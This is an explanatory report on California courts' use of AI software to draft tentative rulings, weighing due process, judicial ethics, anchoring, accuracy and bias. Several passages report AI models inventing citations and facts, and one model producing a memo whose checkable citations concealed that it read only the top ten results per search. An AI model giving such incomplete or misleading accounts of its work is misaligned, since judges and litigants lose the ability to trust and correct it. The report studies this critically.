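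Florida argued that judges could be trusted to use secret information responsibly. Stevens replied that this wrongly assumed the defence lawyer was unnecessary, because debate between the two sides is often essential to finding the truth. He also pointed out that people who speak in confidence may pass on rumours that nobody checks.

How far this reasoning applies to an AI draft depends on whether the draft gives the judge new information or only analysis. A summary of Price's own petition adds no new facts. Omitting the prosecutor's line about the jungle would be a serious mistake, but it would not introduce secret evidence. Courts have long let research attorneys write confidential memos on the understanding that they provide analysis, not new facts.

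It would be different if the software added a fact. Suppose one of its language models had been trained on a news story about the 2006 robbery, and the draft stated that Price had confessed. Nothing in the petition or the court file mentions a confession. If the judge relied on that statement, Price would have lost partly because of an allegation he never had a chance to deny. This would be a problem even if the story were true, since he might have been able to explain the confession.

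Learned Hand's "Deep Verify" check should make this less likely, because a confession with no source should trigger a warning. Telling Price only that the court had used AI would help him less, because he would still need to know about the alleged confession to answer it.

*Gardner* has limits as a precedent. Only two other justices joined Stevens' opinion, though a fourth agreed with its due process reasoning, and Stevens relied heavily on the unique severity of a death sentence. A Wisconsin appeals court later applied the same principle to lesser penalties. But *Gardner* would apply most directly to sentencing, and Price is asking a court to reopen an old conviction. None of the documents CalMatters described proposes using Learned Hand for sentencing.

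### A method kept from view

Price's remaining complaint is that he cannot see how the software reached its recommendation. Eric Loomis made a similar argument about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely people are to reoffend. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

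The company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how it weighed his answers. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) wrote for the state's Supreme Court that the judge had not violated due process. She distinguished *Gardner* because Loomis and the judge had the same report. It listed 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested him before, and he could correct any wrong answers. He could also argue that other evidence showed the scores were inaccurate.

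The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating them as the determining factor in whether to release someone under supervision. Judges also had to give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score had to warn the judge that the formula was secret, that the scores might be racially biased, and that no study had tested the program on people in Wisconsin. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge could consider COMPAS but could not rely on it.

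Another justice, Shirley Abrahamson, agreed with the result but thought the court did not understand the program well enough. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," recalling that the lawyers could answer few of the justices' questions about how the program worked. The court had nevertheless refused to accept a brief from the company that made it.

The decision binds only Wisconsin's courts. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, but declining to hear a case does not mean the Court endorses the ruling. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article on the case, argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect Loomis's due process rights.

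Both sides could cite this decision in an argument about AI drafts. The Los Angeles court could say that if a judge may consider a score from a secret formula, drafting software should be easier to accept. Loomis's high score came with no reasoning for him to attack, but an order denying Price's petition gives reasons and cites cases. Price can therefore show that the order applies the wrong legal test without knowing anything about the software.

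That is a good answer to mistakes visible in the order, but it doesn't address omissions. If the order doesn't mention the jungle remark, Price may never realise that it mattered.

His lawyer, if he had one, could also point out that disclosure was central to the Wisconsin court's reasoning. Loomis knew about COMPAS and had its report, whereas Price would not know that an AI draft existed. The warnings that the Wisconsin court required would also help his argument. If California required them too, each AI draft would come with a page telling the judge about the software's known weaknesses. But Learned Hand had published no test results when CalMatters reported in May, so the most useful warning might be that nobody outside the company and the courts knows how often the software makes mistakes.

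### The law-clerk comparison

McCormack and the Los Angeles court's spokesman compare the AI to clerks and research attorneys, and this comparison is the best reply to most of these claims. The stockyards decisions support it because they allowed subordinates to analyse the evidence and discuss it with the official who would decide.

If a judge may check and sign a draft by a research attorney one year out of law school, it is hard to see why the Constitution would forbid the same judge from doing the same with a draft by software. The judge's own consideration of the case is what protects the defendant. Software could make that easier in some ways, because a draft that links every statement to its source is quicker to check than a memo with no page references.

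But even with human assistants, the labor board's members had to make the decisions themselves. A court that defends AI drafts by comparing them to a clerk's work must therefore accept that a judge cannot just sign them.

Software also differs from a clerk. A research attorney must keep the court's confidences and stay away from cases in which she has a conflict of interest. If her brother were the prosecutor in Price's case, she would tell the judge and someone else would handle the petition. The companies behind the software have interests too. A judge might have to rule in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models Learned Hand uses, and the people suing would want to know if the defendant's model had helped to draft the ruling.

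A contract can require a vendor to maintain confidentiality and report conflicts, but CalMatters does not say whether the Los Angeles contract does so. For the state's AI rule, the Judicial Council of California defined "court staff" to include contractors and other people working for the court. A court's AI policy could therefore cover Learned Hand's employees while they do that work, but the definition does not cover the program itself.

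A judge can also ask a research attorney why her memo ignored the second transcript page. She might admit that she never read it, and the judge would then know to distrust the rest of the memo. The software could give a fluent answer to the same question, but it would be generating a new explanation, which might not describe what caused the omission.

Learned Hand's vendor or one of its suppliers could change the underlying model, which might change the drafts in every courtroom at once. A court could ask for notice of such changes and test the new version before judges used it. Otherwise, good results from an earlier version may be poor evidence of how the current one performs.

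These differences are good reasons for careful contracts and for telling people about the software. They probably would not make a ruling unconstitutional if the judge had read the petition and thought about it independently. They matter more when the judge relies more on the draft.

Some recent scholarship also examines particular uses of AI rather than AI in general. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Todd Smith of the District of Columbia government, John Howard of its Court of Appeals, and Ralph Edezhath. They propose a way to identify where in a court's process high-performing models could work without violating due process. Their definition of an AI tool covers any workflow that uses a typical language model, which would include Learned Hand.

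The due process concerns with the Los Angeles contract depend on how the court uses the software, which can both check citations and draft rulings. Checking whether a prosecutor's citations exist raises almost no concern, because it leaves the judge to decide and adds no facts about the defendant. The concerns are much more serious when the software drafts a denial of a petition from a prisoner without a lawyer.

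### California's judicial ethics canons

Judges' ethical duties may restrict AI drafting more than due process does. The AI task force that wrote California's rule and standard discussed canons 2A and 3B(7) of the state's Code of Judicial Ethics in its June 2025 report for the Judicial Council.

According to the task force, the canons forbid judges from giving up their responsibility to decide cases personally, and from considering facts from outside the case unless they have properly taken judicial notice of them. Judicial notice lets a judge accept certain facts without proof, such as the day of the week on which a date fell. The canons also require judges to always act in a way that promotes public confidence in their integrity and impartiality.

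If the judge relied on the alleged confession in Price's draft, that would violate the rule on outside facts. That rule is easier to apply than *Gardner* because it doesn't require a death sentence, or any sentence.

The task force concluded that the canons "likely prohibit" judges from having AI decide issues or write their opinions. It thought few people would disagree that a judge should not ask ChatGPT to do either. It was less sure about using AI to research or outline legal arguments, and left those choices to individual judges, subject to the canons and any future guidance.

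It is unclear how this fits with the edited tentative rulings that Los Angeles officials describe. On a strict reading, the software wrote the ruling and the judge only corrected it. If the hearing changes nothing, most of the AI text could end up in the final order.

A more lenient reading is that the task force meant to stop judges from letting AI do their work, not from starting with an AI draft. Nobody treats using a research attorney's draft as a breach of the canons, and a judge can still change a tentative ruling.

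The lenient reading is more plausible when the judge has read the papers and could defend the ruling without the draft. Editing alone proves very little, because a judge can correct a misspelt name in an AI draft without deciding anything. The task force contrasted fixing the grammar of one paragraph with writing large sections of a document, to show that how a judge uses a tool affects whether it is acceptable. A five-page draft with a recommended result is much closer to the second use.

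The task force's view does not bind judges. The task force said the state Supreme Court's ethics committees were the right bodies to give guidance, and it expected that guidance to develop. As of early December 2026, no opinion on AI drafting from California's Committee on Judicial Ethics Opinions appears to be public. In August 2025, the committee published an opinion on when judges who used to be prosecutors must disclose that experience or step aside from Racial Justice Act motions for the state's records. A judge handling Price's request for records could consult that opinion about disclosing past work as a prosecutor, but would have very little guidance on disclosing the use of AI drafting software.

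Even a clear breach of the canons would not necessarily help Price. Judges who violate them can face discipline, but he would usually still need to show a legal error to get the ruling overturned.

### Raising a claim about software nobody mentioned

A defendant who doesn't know that a judge used AI cannot object to it. This is the most serious practical problem with all of these claims, because appellate courts often refuse to consider an objection that nobody made in the trial court.

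*Gardner* offers some hope, because Stevens declined to treat the defence lawyer's failure to ask for the confidential part of the report as giving up the claim. But one of his reasons was that Florida had not argued that the lawyer gave it up. The lawyer also had a hint that something was missing, because the judge wrote that he had given both sides the portion "to which they are entitled". An order drafted by software might contain no hint that software was used.

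An AI-drafted order might even include a false statement that the judge has carefully considered the whole record, since orders often contain that sentence and drafting software could add it automatically. The Secretary of Agriculture's order had a similar line. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat that line as conclusive, because doing so would let officials satisfy the law "by mere assertion".

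Five years later, in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court made it much harder to look behind such a statement. It held that the agents' lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. Judge Russell of a federal appeals court later quoted the Court's warning that examining a judge this way "would be destructive of judicial responsibility". Federal courts recognise an exception for strong evidence of bad faith, but a person who doesn't know about the software is unlikely to have such evidence.

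California has applied the rule strictly. A school board voted not to rehire Delfino Garza, a probationary teacher, although an administrative law judge had found no cause to let him go. The board had a duty to examine the hearing record independently, so Garza's lawyer asked one member whether she had read the transcript before voting, and she refused to answer. The trial court softened "read" to "review", but Justice Brauer (1985) held in *Governing Board v. Superior Court (Garza)* that she did not have to answer even the softened question. Garza had argued that he was only checking whether the board had followed the required procedure. Brauer rejected this argument because such questions would inevitably lead into how the members had reached their decision.

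Garza therefore had a right to a decision by people who had examined the record, but almost no way to find out whether they had. Price's lawyer would probably have the same difficulty finding out from the judge whether he had read the second transcript page before signing the AI draft.

A higher court may be able to ask more. In *Funchess v. State* (1979), the Florida Supreme Court ordered a trial judge to say whether he had considered any information unknown to the defendant before sentencing him to death. The judge replied that he had not, but when the court asked for clarification, he said that he had had a confidential part of the background report before him.

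A California appellate court could in principle ask a trial judge whether there was an AI draft, without asking how much it influenced the ruling. The Florida judge's first answer suggests that the question should be specific. A judge who regards Learned Hand as ordinary research software might truthfully say that no undisclosed information was involved. Asking whether any software had summarised the petition or proposed a result would be harder to misunderstand.

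A lawyer could also challenge the court's general practice instead of one judge's reasoning, as the company did in the labor board case. Contracts, policies and usage records might show that judges regularly signed AI drafts within minutes of receiving them. But a court might refuse to release the usage records on the ground that they reveal how judges deliberate.

Even with that evidence, the judge could say that the result would have been the same without the software. The judge who sentenced Loomis said this about Loomis's COMPAS scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court gave that statement considerable weight.

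Price would therefore do better to start with the order's mistake, which was applying the wrong test to his request for a lawyer. Tommie Lynex got a denial overturned on that ground without proving anything about how the judge had prepared it. A due process claim would matter more to a prisoner whose order applies the right test and cites the right cases, but whose petition no judge read.

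## Does reading an AI draft first change what a judge decides?

Reading an AI draft first probably changes what a judge decides in some cases, and this matters most when the draft is wrong. In experiments, arbitrary numbers have shifted judges' awards and sentences, and wrong AI advice has made ordinary people worse at judging guilt. But judges in real criminal courts often depart from computer recommendations, and there is little direct evidence on AI-drafted rulings.

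District Attorney Hochman said in March 2026 that even a law clerk's proposal "greatly influences" where a judge ends up if it comes before the judge has taken a position, according to KFI AM 640. An unnamed Los Angeles judge said that even a judge who rejects the AI's tentative decision may find that "psychologically that has become your reference point". In May, an unnamed judge, possibly the same one, told CalMatters that courts would treat the AI's answer as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". Researchers have tested whether an initial answer influences people's judgments in this way.

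### Anchoring, over-reliance and lack of time

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgment to shift toward the first figure or proposed answer they see. Suppose a judge sees a draft denial of Darnell Price's Racial Justice Act petition, then carefully reads and checks all eleven pages and both attachments. The draft could still anchor the judge, who might give the prosecutor's line about the jungle less weight than they would have without seeing the draft.

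Automation bias is a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A judge might skip Price's attachments because the last thirty drafts were fine, or notice the jungle remark and assume the software had already accounted for it.

A judge who is short of time may sign a bad draft whether a person or an AI wrote it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues estimated in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) that research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each debt collection case in which the creditor requests a judgment because the defendant never responded. In a sample of 92 such requests that staff had reviewed by hand, the court granted every one, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

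Anchoring, time pressure and over-reliance need different remedies. Reading the petition before the draft might reduce anchoring, but it doesn't help a judge who has no time to read the petition. Hiring more judges would ease the time pressure but do little about anchoring. Telling judges how often the software is wrong might reduce over-reliance.

A draft can also change a judge's mind for good reasons, such as by citing a precedent the judge had missed. The worry is that judges who read an incorrect draft may make more mistakes than judges who had no draft.

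### Experiments on judges

Jeffrey Rachlinski, Andrew Wistrich and Chris Guthrie have tested anchoring on sitting judges, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring* summarises their results. In their 2001 experiment, federal magistrate judges decided how much to award a person with serious injuries. Some first had to rule on a frivolous motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit. Those judges awarded 29 per cent less than the others. A blog post by Buck (2008) gives the average awards as $882,000 and $1,249,000.

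Criminal sentences can move in the same way. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, found that experienced legal professionals shifted their sentences towards a demand even when they had set it themselves by throwing dice. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter by the same researchers, describes another experiment in which a computer science student playing the prosecutor demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison for the identical crime. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered the lower one.

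In one of these experiments, Rachlinski's team asked 526 judges to fine a music venue for disturbing its neighbours. The venue was named after its street address, which was "Roadhouse 58" for half of the judges and "Roadhouse 11,866" for the other half. The median fine was $1,000 for Roadhouse 58 and $1,683 for Roadhouse 11,866, and seven judges in the second group set the fine at exactly $11,866.

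Psychologists have several explanations for anchoring. People may start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, or the anchor may make other answers look extreme by comparison. Considering whether an anchor is correct may also bring to mind evidence that supports it. This last explanation is the most worrying for AI drafts, because a judge who asks whether a drafted denial is right may start by looking for weaknesses in Price's petition.

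All these anchors were numbers, though, and pain has no natural dollar value. Price's judge instead has to answer yes or no under a legal test. A draft also gives reasons, which could make it both more persuasive than a bare number and easier to check. So the experiments are good evidence that judges are susceptible to anchoring, but weak evidence of how far a draft order would move them.

### Experiments with AI advice

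*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to the unnamed judge's worry. The researchers asked 150 members of the public in Spain to read witness statements about three defendants and rate each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Participants also saw ratings that they believed came from an AI system, which were right for two defendants and wrong for the last. About half gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's rating, and the rest saw the AI's rating first.

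The results on the misleading case don't strongly support reading the file before the draft, because most of the advantage of judging first disappeared once people saw the AI's rating. Initially, 66 per cent of the people who judged first got the answer right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen the rating. The people who had judged first then saw the rating and chose whether to confirm or change their answer. After that, 43 per cent were right, which was not significantly better than the 34 per cent among people who had the rating from the start.

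When participants confirmed or changed the AI's wrong rating, only 25 of the 150 ended up agreeing with it, and 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 chose "medium", so the wrong advice may have left many people unsure instead of convincing them. Unlike the participants, a judge deciding whether to appoint a lawyer for Price has no middle option.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. When the witness statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not yet seen it. Once everyone had seen the AI's ratings, only about 30 per cent of each group were right on all three misleading cases.

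The participants were laypeople reading a few short statements, with no lawyers to argue with them and no written reasons from the AI. A trained judge might be better at resisting the AI's influence. On the other hand, the researchers had chosen statements that pointed clearly to one answer, and many real petitions are harder.

The debt collection study was more encouraging. Worledge and colleagues worked with Los Angeles judges and research attorneys on software separate from Learned Hand. It checks seven legal requirements, such as whether a sworn statement supports the date of the debtor's last payment, and quotes the evidence for each recommendation. The researchers trained 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases, some with the software and some without. On average, students using the software were right about each requirement 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26 per cent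 less time on it.

They followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. But they caught most of the software's mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than its errors hurt them.

The software's accuracy probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. It was right 87 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the requirement, while the AI in the Spanish study was set to be wrong in a third of cases. The questions were also narrower. A student can confirm a payment date by reading one highlighted sentence, but can't determine from a single sentence whether a closing argument appealed to racial bias. The result is therefore encouraging for checking Ana Ruiz's cleaning log, but much less informative about Price's petition.

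CalMatters also cited a 2025 MIT study as evidence that AI models can reduce critical thinking and brain activity. The study appears to be an experiment in which 54 people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither while researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity. It is very weak evidence about judges because the participants had no case file to check and no proposed ruling to accept or reject. Lower brain activity while writing an essay also does not show that someone would reach the wrong legal decision.

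### Judges who override the software

Judges in criminal cases have received computer advice for years as risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* (2026) and found that this advice had at most modest effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing. In the first randomised field trial, some judges received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that estimates whether a defendant released before trial will miss court or commit another crime. These judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates in predicting new offences did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

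The 70 per cent figure does not measure the tool's influence, because the judges might have made many of the same decisions without it. The comparison with unaided judges is more useful, and it suggests that judges do not defer to whatever a computer recommends. The review also describes a Virginia sentencing study in which the software's influence declined over time.

However, overriding the software does not always protect defendants. In Virginia, race helped predict when judges would depart from the software's advice, and these departures tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. A court that treated overrides as proof of careful review would miss this pattern.

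Officials elsewhere override software much less often. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2 per cent of the time. Judges might also agree with drafting software more often than with a risk score, because disagreeing takes more work. To reject a three-page denial, a judge needs another order to sign as well as a different decision.

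The largest trial of generative AI with judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to different combinations of training and access to JudgeGPT, an assistant built for the country's courts. The judges used nearly 60 per cent of their prompts to request information and about a fifth to delegate more substantial work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from the judge.

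Districts where more judges had both access to the tool and training in it resolved more cases, and their appeal rates did not rise. That is mildly reassuring, but appeals are a poor check on the decisions that worry the Los Angeles judge, because a prisoner like Price cannot appeal an ordinary habeas denial. The researchers also did not test whether a judge who read an AI draft would have ruled differently without it.

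### Do research attorneys' drafts have the same effect?

Hochman's remark about law clerks supports the court's side as well as his own. If a research attorney's memo also anchors the judge, Los Angeles judges have faced this problem for decades, and AI drafts add to it only if they anchor judges more strongly or push more of them in the same direction. None of the experiments above compared an AI draft with a research attorney's.

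An AI draft could influence a judge more or less than an attorney's draft would. A judge may be more suspicious of software than of an attorney they have worked with for ten years. But Learned Hand can draw on the judge's own past rulings, and a draft that sounds like the judge may be harder to read critically.

The argument about direction is more convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges receive 200 petitions that could reasonably go either way, and the draft sways the judge in 40 of them. If half of the research attorneys lean towards denial and half towards appointing a lawyer, their drafts might produce 20 extra denials and 20 extra appointments. If one program writes all the drafts and always leans towards denial, all 40 become denials. The drafts influence each judge equally in both cases, but the court as a whole treats prisoners more harshly when the program writes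 them.

Attorneys may also lean the same way, especially if they share templates. Uniformity can also be a benefit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where courts assign cases at random. If the software tended to apply the correct legal test, its influence would make outcomes depend less on which judge a prisoner got.

### Deciding before reading the draft

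Courts would probably have to adopt safeguards themselves, because the public may not demand them. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants in two experiments rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They generally saw a decision as no less fair when a person reviewed an algorithm's recommendation than when a person decided alone, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, however, human review only partly closed the gap in perceived fairness between algorithmic and human decisions. Public acceptance is therefore poor evidence that judges are reviewing drafts properly.

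The simplest safeguard is to have the judge record a view before opening the draft. In Price's case, the judge would read the petition and write two lines, perhaps "plausible allegation, see jungle remark; appoint lawyer". If the draft then recommended denial, the judge would know there was a disagreement to resolve.

The evidence that people decide better if they answer before seeing an AI's advice is mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one on pretrial risk and one on choosing healthier meals, in which answering first helped. In their own experiments, people's initial answers were better, but the advantage disappeared once they saw the AI's wrong advice. They suggest using AI for a second opinion, with another person or a committee examining any disagreement. For Price, that could mean a second judge reviews the petition whenever the first switches from appointing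 a lawyer to denying one after reading the draft.

Los Angeles officials have not publicly described any rule about judges forming a view before reading the AI draft. Without such a rule, a judge can read the draft first, the order that led to worse first judgments in Agudo's experiments. In Riverside, the software may anchor the attorney, whose memo may then anchor the judge.

In areas of law he knows well, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes decides the case himself before having AI draft the ruling, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). The software plays no part in his initial decision but still saves him some writing. The practice is not yet common. LawSites' *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that in a survey of 112 federal judges, which Rodriguez co-authored, only 1.8 per cent, or about two judges, said they used AI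 to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions.

Alternatively, the software could write a draft for each outcome. A draft appointing a lawyer for Price would have to make the best case for him, so it would be more likely to mention the jungle remark. Research on numerical anchors gives conflicting hints about whether this would work. Rachlinski's team says that counter-anchors are ineffective because people focus on one of the numbers. But a research synthesis quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* found that having several prominent numbers seems to limit anchoring. Neither finding concerns written rulings. The judge would also have twice as much to read.

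A court could also drop the recommendation and have the software only highlight relevant passages. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut the time spent on legal complaints by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting could still miss the jungle remark, but the judge would be reading Price's own pages and might notice it.

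Training may also help. In Pakistan, some judges learned to use JudgeGPT for specific judicial tasks, while others had the same tool but took only a general course on technology and law. The first group was more likely to reach a decision themselves and then ask the software to carry it out. Their training was six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, plus assignments, which would be a small commitment for the six judges in the Los Angeles test. Reading each file before opening the draft would take them far more time, and saving time is the main reason for buying the software.

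## How accurate and fair are such drafts, and could the courts' tests show it?

Nobody has published figures on how accurate or fair Learned Hand's drafts are. The company had released no test results when CalMatters reported in May 2026, and as of early December neither it nor the two courts appear to have released any. Comparable tools have improved quickly but still make serious mistakes. The tests the courts have described could expose a badly flawed tool, but they would probably miss omissions and rare errors.

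### Tests of comparable tools

The best-known accuracy figures for legal research software are now out of date. In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that products which look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

More recent results vary widely by product. In August 2026, Martin and Daniel Ho, who had also worked on the earlier study, compared open-meeting laws in ten states using a survey tool from the research service Westlaw. For Pennsylvania, the tool instead analysed a law on funding municipal pensions. For Tennessee, it gave no answer, although the state has an open meetings act. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, also made mistakes but did substantially better on at least seven of the ten states. In another test, the Westlaw tool found fewer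 than half as many federal crimes as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121 statutory provisions.

Learned Hand also uses general-purpose models, so its drafts may well be better than the Westlaw results suggest. But its search software and instructions affect which documents those models receive, and no outsider has tested them together.

General-purpose models have done well on shorter legal questions. Martin and Ho describe a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors in about 75 per cent of comparisons. The professors rated 3.5 per cent of the AI answers harmful, compared with almost 40 per cent of one colleague's. An error rate for AI drafts therefore means little without one for the attorneys who would otherwise write them. Short hypotheticals also leave out much of a court's work. Ana Ruiz's judge, for example, needs a tool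 that can find the mention of dried juice in several hundred pages.

The closest published figures from Los Angeles are for the debt collection software, which handles much narrower questions than a Racial Justice Act petition raises.

### When a model guesses

A draft is more dangerous if the model behind it guesses instead of declining to answer. Researchers can measure this by asking a model factual questions and, among those it doesn't answer correctly, counting how often it gave a wrong answer rather than none.

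The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it left unanswered. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and leaves 10 unanswered, its rate is 50 per cent, although only 10 of its 90 answers were wrong.

Such a test is also usually closed-book, meaning the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Learned Hand gives its models the briefs and evidence. For example, a model can read in a cleaning log when a supermarket employee swept an aisle, which it could not have learned in training. Its error rate on that question should be far lower than on an obscure fact it has to recall from training.

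A model's tendency to guess still matters when the file has a gap. If the log doesn't record whether anyone checked the aisle after the sweep, a model prone to guessing might write that the employee found the floor clean, where a careful one would point out the gap. A court choosing between models therefore has good reason to ask how often each one guesses.

### Errors that have reached courts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of legal decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases worldwide, as Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. California had more than 130 by August, according to CalMatters.

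The problem may be getting smaller. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though he may add more as decisions come to light. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

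The database can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents contained no mistakes, or contained mistakes that nobody noticed. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the October version, counted 1,492 American entries. All but about 20 involved lawyers or people representing themselves, and the exceptions included experts and prosecutors as well as judges. Judges probably do make fewer of these mistakes, but theirs are also harder to catch. An opponent looks for faults in a lawyer's brief and a judge can punish the lawyer, while the only person checking a judge's order may be a losing party who can't afford an appeal.

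Two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft orders containing hallucinations. Martin and Ho report that one judge attributed invented quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when they had succeeded.

False citations can also get into an order through a lawyer's papers. In a San Diego dispute over visits to a family dog, a lawyer cited cases that did not exist. The opposing lawyer failed to notice and cited the same cases in a proposed order, which a court commissioner approved. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal let the order stand because the appealing side had missed its chance to object, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026). The appellate judges also fined a lawyer $5,000 and warned judges to verify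 authorities before signing orders, as Daily Journal reported in *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

This is a point in Learned Hand's favour, because two lawyers and a commissioner missed those citations, and a tool that looks up every case in a proposed order should have caught them in seconds.

A Georgia criminal case, *Payne v. State*, had a more serious outcome for the people responsible. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having relied on AI material that included two invented cases and misrepresented two others. In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back.

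According to The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*, the Nevada County district attorney initially told a newspaper about a single faulty brief. Prosecutors eventually admitted to errors in four criminal cases. The office said an audit going back 18 months had found no pattern beyond those four, but CalMatters could not establish whether the office had made the audit public. The judge whom the appeals court appointed in August to consider sanctions may be able to test the office's claim.

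The public examples of AI errors in Los Angeles come from lawyers. A judge there ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99 for filing motions with nonexistent cases and invented quotations, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. A sanction of $1,000 would have required a report to the State Bar.

No confirmed AI error in a Los Angeles tentative ruling appears to be public, but that is only weak evidence that the drafts are accurate. Six judges may not have produced many rulings with the tool, and a lawyer who found a mistake in one could not tell whether software had made it.

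### What a source check catches

If Learned Hand's links and its final check of each sentence work as described, they should catch an invented case, because there would be nothing to link to, and a sentence that goes further than its source. For example, if a draft stated that Ruiz had admitted seeing the juice before she fell, but linked to testimony in which she said only that the aisle was well lit, the software should flag the mismatch.

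Software that only checks whether a cited source exists would miss some mistakes. When Kyle Kjoller filed a habeas petition against his detention in Nevada County, prosecutors replied with nonexistent citations. They also relied on an irrelevant provision of the California Constitution, according to *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, an account by Civil Rights Corps, which filed the petition. Because that provision exists, the software would have to determine from its text that it did not authorise the detention.

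A source check covers only the sentences in the draft, so it can't catch omissions. The draft denial of Darnell Price's petition could therefore pass despite leaving out the jungle remark. It could also pass despite applying the wrong test to his request for a lawyer, as long as it quoted that test accurately.

A draft that weighs evidence badly can pass in the same way. In Luis Ortega's case, a draft might state that the officer saw the gun through the window, and link to the police report. It might then mention the tinted glass in half a sentence and recommend denying the motion. Both statements have a source, but a judge would still need to decide whether anyone could have seen through that glass at night.

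Martin and Ho found an example of a hidden omission when they asked Claude Fable 5 to examine how a federal agency had answered public objections when it withdrew its environmental rules. In 18 minutes, the model searched 88,800 comments, read more than 500,000 words and wrote a memo with verifiable citations. They considered the memo a strikingly useful start, but when they looked at the model's steps, they found that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search. A reader who checked every citation would have found nothing wrong and would not have known how many relevant comments the model had never opened.

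The same could happen with a death penalty record, where a model can't process forty boxes of paper at once and the software has to select from them. A list of the pages the software did not select would help the judge more than another round of citation checks, but the company's public descriptions of the product do not mention one.

### Testing a machine for bias

Klapper did not tell CalMatters that his product was free of bias. "I'm saying we can test it and people have tested it," he said, and he called that an advantage over humans.

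He is right that software is easier to test. Suppose a court takes 400 old motions to suppress and makes two versions of each, identical except that the defendant is Luis Ortega in one and Connor Walsh in the other. A judge who read both would notice that only the name had changed, but the software can process each version with no memory of the other. Suppose its recommendations differed in 40 pairs. With no bias, those pairs should split about evenly between denial only for Ortega and denial only for Walsh. If the split were 30 to ten against Ortega, the court would have reason to suspect bias, since chance would produce such a lopsided split less than once in 400 tests.

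Researchers can also test judges by giving different groups of them different versions of a case, as the anchoring experiments did. That can reveal a bias across a group but little about any one judge. With software, a court can test the exact product it plans to use.

Language models have shown this kind of bias before. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models short texts in either African American English or standard American English and asked for decisions about the speakers. Given only these texts, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English of a crime, and to sentence them to death in a hypothetical murder case. Those models are several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones. It is still a reason to test, because prisoners without lawyers write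 their petitions in their own words.

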